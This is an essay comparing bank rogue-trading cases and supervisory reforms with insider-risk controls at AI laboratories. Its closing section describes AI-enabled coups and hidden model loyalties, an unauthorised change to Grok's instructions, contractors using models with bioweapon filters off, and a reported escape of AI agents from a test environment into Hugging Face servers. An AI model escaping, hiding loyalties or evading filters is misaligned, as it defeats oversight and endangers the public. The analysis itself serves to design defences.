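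In November 2012 the jury convicted Kweku Adoboli of fraud but acquitted him of false accounting, and the judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. The acquittals did not establish that colleagues had approved his trades, and prosecutors charged nobody else. Years later, he and Kerviel again blamed institutional pressure and incentives in interviews with The Banker, a trade magazine, according to Gulf Analytica's *Rogue Trading Exposed*. Leeson told the same magazine that banks' risk and compliance departments had improved substantially.

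Five days after the verdict, the FSA fined UBS £29.7 million. It started with £42.4 million, which was 15% of the annual revenue of the division that included Adoboli's desk, and took off 30% because the bank settled early. The FSA counted an earlier fine for poor supervision in another business against UBS, but decided that this was balanced by the bank having reported the loss promptly and been the victim of a fraud.

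The fine was about 2% of the trading loss, and it fell on shareholders who had already borne that loss. In 2008, the French banking regulator had fined Société Générale €4 million, less than 0.1% of what Kerviel lost. UBS took back bonuses and withheld deferred pay worth more than £34 million from employees involved in the failures, which was more than its own fine. Its chief executive, Oswald Grübel, resigned ten days after Adoboli's confession.

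UBS had given the FSA the findings of the bank's 2008 review of rogue trading, and the regulator had been satisfied with the plans to correct the weaknesses.

### Barings' directors

Leeson pleaded guilty in Singapore and was sentenced to six and a half years in prison. In Britain, the government asked the courts to disqualify Barings' directors. When a company becomes insolvent, the court must disqualify any director whose conduct shows they are unfit to manage a company. The ban lasts between two and fifteen years. The government does not have to prove dishonesty, because serious incompetence is enough.

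Several directors accepted bans without a full trial. Three contested theirs in *Re Barings plc (No 5)*: Andrew Tuckey, the deputy chairman; Ron Baker, head of the financial products group; and Anthony Gamby, who was responsible for settlements. The judge disqualified all three, and in 2000 the Court of Appeal rejected Baker's appeal.

The judgment set out a principle that courts still use. Directors must keep learning enough about the company's business to do their jobs. They may delegate tasks and, within reason, trust the people who do them, but they must still supervise those people. How closely they must supervise depends on the circumstances, including the director's role. The judge added that higher pay generally implies greater responsibility, which was a problem for directors whose bonuses had depended on the profits they failed to question.

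Under this principle, senior managers in London could leave it to Simon Jones in Singapore to carry out the 1994 audit's recommendations. But someone in London had to check whether he had, for example by asking who had signed the latest reconciliation.

### Daiwa's eight weeks of silence

Daiwa's senior managers faced a different accusation because they joined the deception after the trader confessed. Yamada's *The Daiwa Bank Case* summarises and translates the Osaka District Court's judgment, which reconstructs what they did.

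Toshihide Iguchi's letter reached the bank's president, Akira Fujita, on 24 July 1995. Within a week, a director sent to New York had confirmed that Iguchi had sold securities without permission and that the bank had lost $1.1 billion. Fujita decided to keep this from the American authorities, and the bank investigated with Iguchi's cooperation. On 8 August, Fujita told a senior official at Japan's Ministry of Finance. According to Yamada, the ministry replied that it was "not a good time to open this up".

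Meanwhile, the New York branch filed a false report with the Federal Reserve, and managers forged statements to hide the missing securities. They did not contact American lawyers until 25 August. Daiwa told the American authorities on 18 September, eight weeks after Fujita received the letter.

In November 1995, American regulators ordered Daiwa to close its banking business in the United States within three months. The bank later pleaded guilty to 16 charges and paid a $340 million fine. Iguchi went to prison, as did Masahiro Tsuda, the New York branch manager, who was sentenced to two months for his part in the concealment. Daiwa could probably have kept its American business if it had reported the loss in July, though regulators would still have had to consider the earlier false statements about Iguchi's duties.

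Shareholders then sued Daiwa's directors on the bank's behalf. In September 2000 the Osaka court ordered 11 current and former directors to pay a total of about $775 million. Kenji Yasui, a former New York manager, was liable for $530 million of this, for trading losses after he took over the branch. The rest covered the fine and $10 million in legal fees. Each director was liable for between $70 million and $245 million of that part, depending on how many of the charges they could have prevented.

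Of the controls that could have caught Iguchi, the court faulted only the way inspectors checked the bonds that Daiwa kept at another bank, Bankers Trust. The inspectors obtained the statements through Iguchi's own department instead of directly from Bankers Trust, which let him forge them. The court declined to find that the separation of duties was inadequate, because it could not establish how Iguchi had carried out his trades. It also held that the lack of compulsory leave was not negligence.

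Fujita was not liable for that failing, because the president of a large bank could rely on the directors in charge unless he had reason to doubt them. The British principle in *Re Barings* also depends on each director's role, so it differs less from this ruling than it seems to. Fujita was liable for the concealment. The directors argued that they had relied on the ministry, but the court found too little evidence that it had ordered them to stay silent. The court also held that business judgment does not include deciding whether to obey the law, at home or abroad.

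The directors appealed, and in December 2001 they and other defendants settled for ¥250 million, about $2 million. The shareholders had a strong reason to accept, because Daiwa was about to join a new holding company and they might have lost the right to continue the case. As with Kerviel, the original award was far more than those who owed it could have paid.

### Who ran the inquiries

Courts and the public learned much of what they know about these losses from inquiries that had limited access to the people involved.

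| Inquiry | Who commissioned it | Missing or limited evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Board of Banking Supervision on Barings | Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer | Leeson's account, and full access to the Singapore office's records |
| Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group on Allfirst | The boards of Allied Irish Banks and Allfirst | Rusnak's account |
| Société Générale's internal investigation | The bank, reporting to a committee of its board | Interviews with Kerviel's assistant and his first manager on the desk |
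| Independent investigation at UBS | UBS, at the request of the FSA and FINMA | Findings about specific individuals |

The Allfirst inquiry is often called the Ludwig report after Eugene Ludwig, who led Promontory. Like the British report on Barings, it relied on managers' recollections that the trader had no chance to contradict. Had the traders given their accounts, investigators could have checked specific claims, such as that a manager had approved a trade, against emails and records. This would not have settled every dispute, since someone facing prison has good reason to spread the blame.

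The body that commissions an inquiry can also have an interest in its findings. Three of the four inquiries in the table reported to the bank that had suffered the loss or to its parent. The Board of Banking Supervision was part of the Bank of England, which had supervised Barings. The Board's report nevertheless criticised the Bank for letting Barings exceed a limit on large exposures.

Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister judged Barings' managers more harshly than the British inquiry, which had blamed poor controls and confusion. The managers claimed they had not known about account 88888 or that the money they sent was for its margin. If that was true, the inspectors wrote, it strongly suggested that key managers had been grossly negligent or wilfully blind. Krawiec quotes this finding in *The Return of the Rogue* as evidence that others at Barings knew or should have known.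 Whether managers knew or only should have known matters a great deal for a criminal charge, but much less for disqualification, since a director can be unfit in either case.

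## What supervisors require of banks

Supervisors have responded to rogue trading mainly by publishing guidance on controls, making banks hold capital against fraud and error, and making named executives answer for particular parts of the business.

### Guidance on controls

The Basel Committee, whose members are bank supervisors from the main financial centres, published its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* in 1998, three years after Barings collapsed. Its principles cover matters such as management oversight, separated duties and the correction of weaknesses, but they are general and leave much of the detail to each bank. The Committee still lists the document as current.

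Britain's FSA gave more specific advice. Within seven weeks of Société Générale announcing its loss in January 2008, it had spoken informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London and published the advice in issue 25 of its newsletter, *Market Watch*. The advice covered suspense accounts, password protection, separation of duties and the quality of reports to managers. Mondaq's *Rogue trading tips to tighten up your systems and controls* summarises other points, including a check on cancelled or amended trades that had a large effect on profit. It adds that most trading firms probably had these procedures already.

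Issue 29 of the newsletter followed in October 2008. It also covered confirmations, margin, profit attribution and trades at off-market rates (prices far from those available in the market), according to the law firm Katten's *London Update* (2008). Kweku Adoboli later used false trades at such prices at UBS. The FSA found that in 2011 the bank's trade-entry systems still had no automatic filter for off-market or unusually large trades.

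The October 2010 guidelines from the Committee of European Banking Supervisors are the most detailed of the three. They contain 17 principles, several of which address weaknesses that Jérôme Kerviel had exploited, although the committee did not name his bank.

| What CEBS asked banks to do | What Société Générale had done |
|---|---|
| Limit the face value of positions as well as the net amount | Limited the desk's net position to €125 million |
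| Compare both sides of internal trades every day | Compared them once a month |
| Be able to trace unusual margin to a trade and a trader | Checked the broker's total |
| Investigate every question from an exchange thoroughly | Relied on Kerviel and his manager to answer Eurex |

CEBS also suggested that banks test their own defences by misusing passwords, forging documents and booking false entries. It wanted banks to pay control staff for meeting their own objectives, regardless of how much the desks they check earn.

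Banks supported most of this but objected to some details. CEBS's *Summary of the Public hearing* (2010) records a complaint that limits on each trader's gross position are impractical when several traders share a book. Other respondents warned that cutting bonuses after operational losses could discourage staff from reporting them. The objection is serious because a manager who will lose money by reporting a suspicious trade has a reason to accept the trader's excuse. CEBS left it to banks to counteract this effect. They could, for example, cut bonuses for late reporting instead of for the loss itself.

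Adoboli confessed eleven weeks after the deadline for national supervisors to apply the guidelines. One of his false internal trades had appeared as an exception in a daily reconciliation at UBS from mid-July until he reversed it in August. The bank was making the kind of comparison CEBS wanted here, but a junior employee accepted his explanation. Supervisors therefore have to find out what a bank's staff do when records differ, as well as telling the bank which records to compare.

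Banks have also written their own standards. *Front Office Supervision of Wholesale Traded Markets* (2025), published by the industry standards body FMSB, sets out good practice for supervising traders and staff who deal with clients. Each firm adapts it to the nature, scale and complexity of its business.

### Capital for operational risk

Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Basel II, the international standard the Committee published in 2004, introduced a separate capital requirement for operational risk, which includes fraud.

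The simplest way for banks to calculate the capital requirement was to take 15% of gross income. The Basel Committee's Standardised Approach divided a bank into eight business lines, including trading and sales, and used each line's gross income as a proxy for its risk. Under the Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank could instead build its own model to estimate the annual loss that it would exceed only once in 1,000 years.

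Few banks had more than a decade of good loss data from which to estimate such a rare event. Banks added other banks' losses and imagined scenarios to their own data, and the estimate depended heavily on how they combined them. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) concluded that the models were too complex and too hard to compare, and that they had eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios. In December 2017 the Committee replaced all the Basel II methods with a single formula.

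The current calculation starts with the business indicator, a measure of size based on a bank's interest, fees and trading results, averaged over three years. The Basel Committee requires 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €20 billion, this comes to

(12% × €1 billion) + (15% × €19 billion) = €2.97 billion.

The formula then multiplies this amount, called the business indicator component (BIC), by a number that reflects the bank's past losses:

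multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8).

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the past ten years. When LC equals BIC, the multiplier is 1.

Suppose the bank has lost an average of €200 million a year. The table compares its requirement with what it would be in two other cases. In one, better controls on a trading desk have saved €1 million a year for all ten years. In the other, the bank has also suffered a single rogue-trading loss of €2 billion.

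| | Usual losses | Better controls on one desk | One €2 billion fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | €200 million | €199 million | €400 million |
| Loss component | €3.00 billion | €2.985 billion | €6.00 billion |
| Multiplier | 1.003 | 1.001 | 1.245 |
| Capital required | €2.979 billion | €2.974 billion | €3.698 billion |

Ten years of better controls reduce the capital requirement by about €4.4 million. If capital costs the bank 10% a year, it saves €440,000 annually, perhaps enough to employ a few people. The saving also builds up gradually, because the ten-year average falls by only €100,000 in the first year.

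The fraud raises the capital requirement by about €720 million for ten years, until the loss drops out of the average. At the same 10%, this costs the bank €72 million a year, which is modest beside the €2 billion it lost. The extra capital is unlikely to make a bank careful if the risk of losing €2 billion did not. And a bank with very poor controls that has not yet had a large fraud holds no more capital than a well-run bank with the same income and losses.

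Many countries have removed even this small incentive. The Committee lets supervisors set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, which would make the requirement €2.97 billion in all three columns. Banks must still publish the same information about their losses.

- **Australia and Canada:** Both began using the new approach in early 2023. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* shows that Canada counts past losses and Australia does not.
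- **European Union:** The new approach has applied since January 2025, with no adjustment for past losses.
- **United Kingdom:** It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, also with no adjustment.
- **United States:** Regulators proposed a version in July 2023 that counted past losses. Banks opposed the wider package, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced plans to rewrite it.

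Ignoring past losses makes the requirement depend almost entirely on a bank's size. It can still be reasonable, because a bank that has just suffered a fraud may have replaced the managers and repaired the controls, so its history can exaggerate its present risk.

Capital can still help a bank survive a fraud. The large bank in the example could absorb a €2 billion loss with its operational risk capital alone. A smaller bank with an indicator of €1 billion would need to hold only €120 million, far less than the £827 million that Nick Leeson lost.

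### Making named executives responsible

After Barings collapsed, no manager accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities during 1994. British regulators had similar trouble establishing personal responsibility at other banks. The FSA tried to fine John Pottage £100,000 for being too slow to correct weak controls at UBS's wealth management business in Britain, which he had run. In 2012 a tribunal rejected the case because the FSA had not proved that his actions were unreasonable.

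Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016. Regulators must approve the most senior managers before they start. Each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how all the responsibilities fit together. The bank must also certify every year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm, including many traders, are fit for their jobs. Almost all staff must follow conduct rules, such as acting with integrity.

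Senior managers also have a duty of responsibility. A regulator can penalise one if it shows three things:

1. The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time.
3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this requirement before it took effect. The regime therefore makes the second point much easier to prove than it was before 2016, but the third is still difficult. Whether a manager took reasonable steps depends on what they knew, how they delegated the work and whether they checked it, much as in the court rulings on Barings' directors.

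Clear statements of responsibility could have helped at UBS, where the handover of support and controls for Adoboli's desk was still incomplete when he confessed. A senior manager responsible for the handover would have had a strong personal reason to ask who was receiving the desk's reports.

Other financial centres have adopted parts of the British model.

| Place | Main requirement | Consequence for the manager |
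|---|---|---|
| Australia, for banks since 2024 | Registered executives must take reasonable steps to prevent certain breaches | Loss of deferred bonus, or disqualification |
| Hong Kong, since 2017 | Licensed securities firms must name managers in charge of eight core functions | Discipline under existing powers |
| Singapore, since 2021 | Guidelines ask firms to identify senior managers and define their duties | No separate penalty, but the regulator considers how well the firm follows the guidelines |

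Australia's regime links responsibility to pay most directly, since banks must normally defer at least 40% of these executives' bonuses for four years. Hong Kong's regime mainly makes it easier to identify who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Public penalties under the British regime have been rare, and the two best known did not involve rogue trading. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer at TSB when a computer migration locked customers out of their accounts. The PRA found that he had not done enough to make sure the bank's main supplier was ready. Accepting a supplier's assurance without testing it is very similar to accepting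 a trader's explanation of a break without checking it.

The regime may be effective despite the few fines, because managers who fear a penalty may take more care. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But those firms were answering their own supervisor, and the survey measured opinions rather than misconduct.

In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed to make the regime cheaper. The Treasury wanted to remove the certification rules from legislation so that regulators could replace them with something simpler. The regulators proposed smaller changes for 2026, including letting firms report changes to statements of responsibilities in batches every six months. That interval is longer than the five months between the transfer of Adoboli's desk and his confession. A late report to the regulator does little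 harm if the bank updates its own records immediately, but a bank that was also late updating its own records could repeat UBS's mistake.

### Whether regulation reduced rogue trading

UBS shows most clearly that guidance can fail. Its 2008 review took the FSA's March newsletter into account and, according to the FSA, found no evidence of a weakness that someone could systematically exploit for long. Within five months, Adoboli was concealing trades. A 2010 follow-up concluded that communication and training had dealt with the staff's reluctance to challenge traders, but nine months later the bank had lost $2.3 billion.

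One failure does not show that the guidance was useless. Other banks may have read the same newsletter and closed a gap before a trader used it, and nobody would have heard about the fraud this prevented.

The record since 2011 is more encouraging. Four banks lost more than $1 billion to rogue traders between 1994 and 2011: Barings, Daiwa, Société Générale and UBS. No bank is known to have done so in the 15 years since. If such losses had continued at random at the earlier rate, the chance of a gap this long would be about 4%. But more than 12 years also passed between Daiwa's loss and Société Générale's, and banks' controls were still inadequate when that gap ended.

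Other changes may also explain the quiet period. After the 2008 financial crisis, American law limited banks' betting with their own money, and regulators pushed many private derivatives into clearing houses, which keep records that traders cannot edit. Both reforms removed opportunities for rogue traders, though that was not their main purpose. Personal accountability has not eliminated rogue trading. Travis Klein began his fraud at Macquarie four years after the British regime took effect, although the resulting loss was far smaller than UBS's.

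Counting detected frauds can make a successful rule look harmful. Suppose 100 traders a year hide losses and banks catch 20 of them. A new rule deters 40 traders and helps banks catch half of the remaining 60. Detected cases rise from 20 to 30, although the number of frauds has fallen by 40%.

Supervisors could get better evidence from the tests that CEBS suggested, in which a bank books false entries to see whether its staff notice. If many banks booked the same kinds of false trade before and after a new rule, supervisors could compare how many staff found and how long they took. Supervisors could then tell whether detection had improved, without waiting years for another large loss, but they would not know how many traders the rule had deterred.

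## What the banking record suggests for AI laboratories

AI laboratories, like banks, depend on a few productive employees and trust them with a great deal. A trader can commit the bank's money within seconds, and a researcher may be able to copy one of the laboratory's models, change how it behaves or use it for private purposes.

Some writers fear that insiders could do far more harm by misusing a model than Jérôme Kerviel did by trading futures. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but AI systems could eventually do much of their work. Leaders might build AI systems loyal only to them, or keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. An insider might also give a widely used model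 a hidden loyalty. This is a forecast, and a coup may be very unlikely, but laboratories would need to control access to their models anyway, because an insider could also sell one or sabotage it.

### Borrowing the three lines of defence

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggested that AI companies copy the structure banks use. Researchers and product developers would be the first line, risk and legal staff the second, and internal audit the third. Large technology companies already had internal auditors, but they often neglected the risks that AI poses to society. Medium-sized laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, usually had none. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) added that internal auditors should report directly to the board and could receive complaints from whistleblowers, but warned that senior managers can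 capture the auditors.

Schuett acknowledges that little evidence supports the model. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation used it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. UBS had all three lines when Kweku Adoboli lost $2.3 billion. Laboratories can therefore probably learn more from how particular controls failed than from banks' organisation charts.

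Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Outside checks of these companies have mostly covered their models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes computer security certificates and outside tests of dangerous capabilities, but reports little evidence that anyone checks how the companies govern themselves.

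The table adapts four bank controls to a laboratory.

| Bank control | Version for a laboratory | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation of duties | Whoever changes a model or its instructions cannot approve the change or edit the log | One employee's secret change | A change that both employees want |
| Reconciliation | Staff compare computing use with approved projects | A large unapproved training run | New instructions, which need almost no computing |
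| Independent product control | Evaluators choose their own tests and report outside the development team | Misleading test results | Behaviour that the tests do not trigger |
| Compulsory leave | Another employee takes over sensitive access for a while | A scheme that needs regular upkeep | A stolen copy |

### Changing a model or its instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the standing instructions for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI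 had given a similar explanation for an incident that February.

xAI already required a review, but an employee could change the live instructions without one. Société Générale had the same weakness when its software let Kerviel enter adjustments that normally only assistants entered. The remedy is for the live system to reject any change that lacks a second person's approval. Urgent repairs at 3 a.m. would then need two people on call, which is a small cost for a chatbot with millions of users.

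xAI promised further checks on employees and began publishing Grok's instructions, so that the public could review each change. Publication helps only if the published instructions are the ones Grok is using. An insider could change the live copy and leave the public one alone, so someone else has to compare them regularly.

The public also has only xAI's account, so it is hard to judge what "unauthorised" means here. Engadget noted that the company did not disclose what had happened to the staff responsible. A specialist quoted by Newsday pointed out that the people in charge of such systems can easily manipulate the answers. Requiring a second employee to approve changes offers little protection against them if both employees work for the person who wants the change.

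A criminal case in finance shows how someone might tamper with a model after its approval. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Jian Wu, who built models to forecast the prices of shares and other investments at the hedge fund Two Sigma, which prosecutors did not name. They allege that between 2021 and 2023 Wu waited until the firm had approved his models and then secretly changed their parameters, the numbers that determine their forecasts. They also allege that he tested models on data that gave a false picture of how they would perform. The firm paid him about $23 million in year-end compensation. Wu is a fugitive, and these remain allegations.

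If the charges are accurate, the firm approved one model and traded with another. A laboratory can check for this with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if even one number in the file does. The reviewer records the hash of the approved model, and a system outside the developers' control compares it with the hash of the model in use. This works only if the reviewer tested the right things, so evaluators should choose the test data themselves, just as product control should get prices from a source the trader cannot alter.

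Prosecutors also allege that after the firm discovered the scheme, Wu made more changes to hide the earlier ones. At Allfirst, after a manager told John Rusnak that confirmations were missing, he produced forged ones. A laboratory that suspects tampering should therefore save a copy of the model and suspend the employee's access before asking for an explanation.

In January 2025 the SEC fined Two Sigma $90 million for failing to address vulnerabilities the firm had identified in its investment models, according to Caproasia. Macquarie had also been aware of weaknesses before Travis Klein's fraud.

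Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published relatively detailed plans for controlling its own staff. In October 2024 it set out non-binding plans to require code review and more than one person's authorisation before anyone could gain access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence, but it would no longer cover sophisticated insiders at all (Anthropic, 2026). Although the company called this revision minor, it was a large one for the purpose of stopping a rogue employee, because skilled employees with legitimate access are the people most able to tamper with a model.

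The company's later plans are more ambitious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees. Anthropic had not reached this state, which it calls "eyes on everything", by August, when it acknowledged in its risk report that some monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to commentary by ai.rud.is (2026). A bank that monitored only most of its traders would have the same problem, since a dishonest trader could look for an unmonitored desk.

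### Matching computing use to approved projects

Training or running a large model takes many specialised chips, and their use leaves records. Suppose a laboratory rents 100,000 chips for a week, or 16.8 million chip-hours. If approved projects account for 16.3 million, someone has to explain the other 500,000, which is equivalent to running about 3,000 chips all week. Failed jobs and idle machines might account for all of it. Staff should take the total from the chip owner's bill, which researchers cannot edit. A laboratory with its own data centre could use readings that the building's operators collect.

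Checking only totals would miss smaller misuse. If an insider retrained a model in 1,000 chip-hours, the job would use only 0.006% of the week's computing. The insider could also label it with an approved project's name, much as Kerviel disguised his bets as hedged trades. Staff therefore need to check individual jobs too, for example by choosing some at random and asking the project's leader to produce the results. They should also check every job that reads the weights of an unreleased model, however small the job is.

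An incident at Anthropic shows why a comparison with banks could be useful. A few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and then used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

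Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data, but the access had been open for several weeks. If Anthropic had compared each key's use with the work it had assigned, it might have noticed sooner, without the tip.

### Rotating sensitive access

Banks require traders to take leave partly because many frauds need daily attention. Tampering with an AI model may not need such attention, because the altered model keeps behaving as the insider intended. A stand-in could cover the insider's work for two weeks and notice nothing. Compulsory leave would work better against an insider who has to keep hiding unapproved computing jobs or answering questions about them.

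Rotation also creates a risk that banks hardly face. If three employees at a time can copy a model's weights, and the laboratory replaces all three every six months, 12 people will have had access after two years. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing a copy, however long their access lasts, rotation raises the chance of a theft from 0.3% to about 1.2%.

Temporary access avoids most of this problem. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to replace permanent access to weights with temporary permissions limited to what employees needed. Employees would have to state a reason and get a colleague's approval. Like rotation, this prevents one person from controlling something for years without anyone asking why. A laboratory could also have stand-ins cover for the few people who run the approval system, since they could most easily grant themselves access.

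### When the insider is the chief executive

These controls are weaker at a laboratory than at a bank for three reasons. First, counterparties and daily payments can expose a false trade, but a secret change to a model involves neither. If the laboratory rents its chips, their owner can supply some outside evidence. Second, a bank can close an unauthorized position once it finds it, but a laboratory cannot retrieve every copy of a stolen model, so finding the theft quickly may not help. Third, a rogue trader usually has several managers above him, but the insider at a laboratory may be the chief executive, who can dismiss the people responsible for the controls.

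Anthropic's policy addresses this last problem in its recommendations for the industry. Once AI can do the work of a laboratory's researchers or greatly speed up progress, companies should be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not greatly increase the risk of a catastrophe. This would probably require restrictions on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Its commitments to monitor insiders, such as the central logs, are goals it can revise.

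Anthropic's reporting lines also meet at the chief executive. Internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and staff comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They send the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

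This resembles Allfirst, where the treasurer was responsible for both trading profits and the controls on trading. Anthropic's board does receive the staff's comments, and at least 200 employees see the full report, so a chief executive would find it hard to hide a disagreement. But the evaluators would be more independent if they could send their findings to the board before the chief executive approved them.

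Anthropic also lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. They can choose between recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The recipients must include a board member if the complaint is about that officer. Complaints about the chief executive need the same route.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need some protection from dismissal. In early October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company called this a breach of trust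 and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

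Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing what they believe is their job, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI has not disclosed which information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair.

The effect on other staff depends only partly on the answer. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. Staff who do not know what they can disclose may tell an evaluator less than the rules allow. Rusnak's threats gave Allfirst's back-office staff a more obvious reason to keep quiet.

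A laboratory could reduce this problem by writing down what employees may tell an evaluator and naming someone who can settle doubtful cases the same day. It could also require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who checks the company's safety. The laboratory would still need to be able to fire such an employee for misconduct, just as a bank needs to be able to fire a controller who leaks customers' data. But the executives whose work the employee was checking should not make the decision, and those who do should give the employee the specific evidence.

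A general promise not to retaliate would probably not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic's policy includes a promise to protect staff who report possible breaches of it, but a company that had made such a promise could still say, as OpenAI does, that it punished the mishandling of information. Someone independent would still have to decide whether that explanation is right.

### Outside evaluators inside laboratories

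The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors work inside the company. These monitors would not depend on the laboratory for promotion, and could see much more than an evaluator who only receives a finished model. Their independence would still depend on who pays them, who can end their contract and whether they can obtain evidence directly. A monitor who asks the development team for a selection of logs would take the same risk as Daiwa's inspectors, who got custody statements through Toshihide Iguchi's own department.

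Anthropic has rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewer's income should not depend entirely on companies like it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers see almost everything that Anthropic removes from the public version, and may criticise the company publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential details.

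These are good rules, but Anthropic requires a review only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The company may send the report to reviewers up to a week after it goes to the board, so a review can begin after the chief executive has approved the report. It asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have them finish before the board considers the report, which would give their objections a better chance of changing a decision.

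Anthropic also plans to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures. The firm will not judge whether the results were sound. Staff at Société Générale missed Kerviel's fraud while mostly following procedure, so a reviewer who confirms that the laboratory logged every change to a model should also check what several of those changes did.

Gomez and colleagues discuss having a permanent head of internal audit bring in outside specialists. The head of audit would know the company and could control who sees its secrets, while the specialists would supply technical skill and some independence. More access improves the audit but gives more people a chance to leak or steal something, so the paper suggests options such as access for a limited time or in a secure room. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies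 that sign it to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage serious risks adequately, and lets them use their own staff or outsiders.

The pace of model releases is another reason to have evaluators on site. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a laboratory would release three models between annual audits, and its employees could use each one internally before release. An evaluator on site all year could examine the controls on a new model while the laboratory still had time to fix them.
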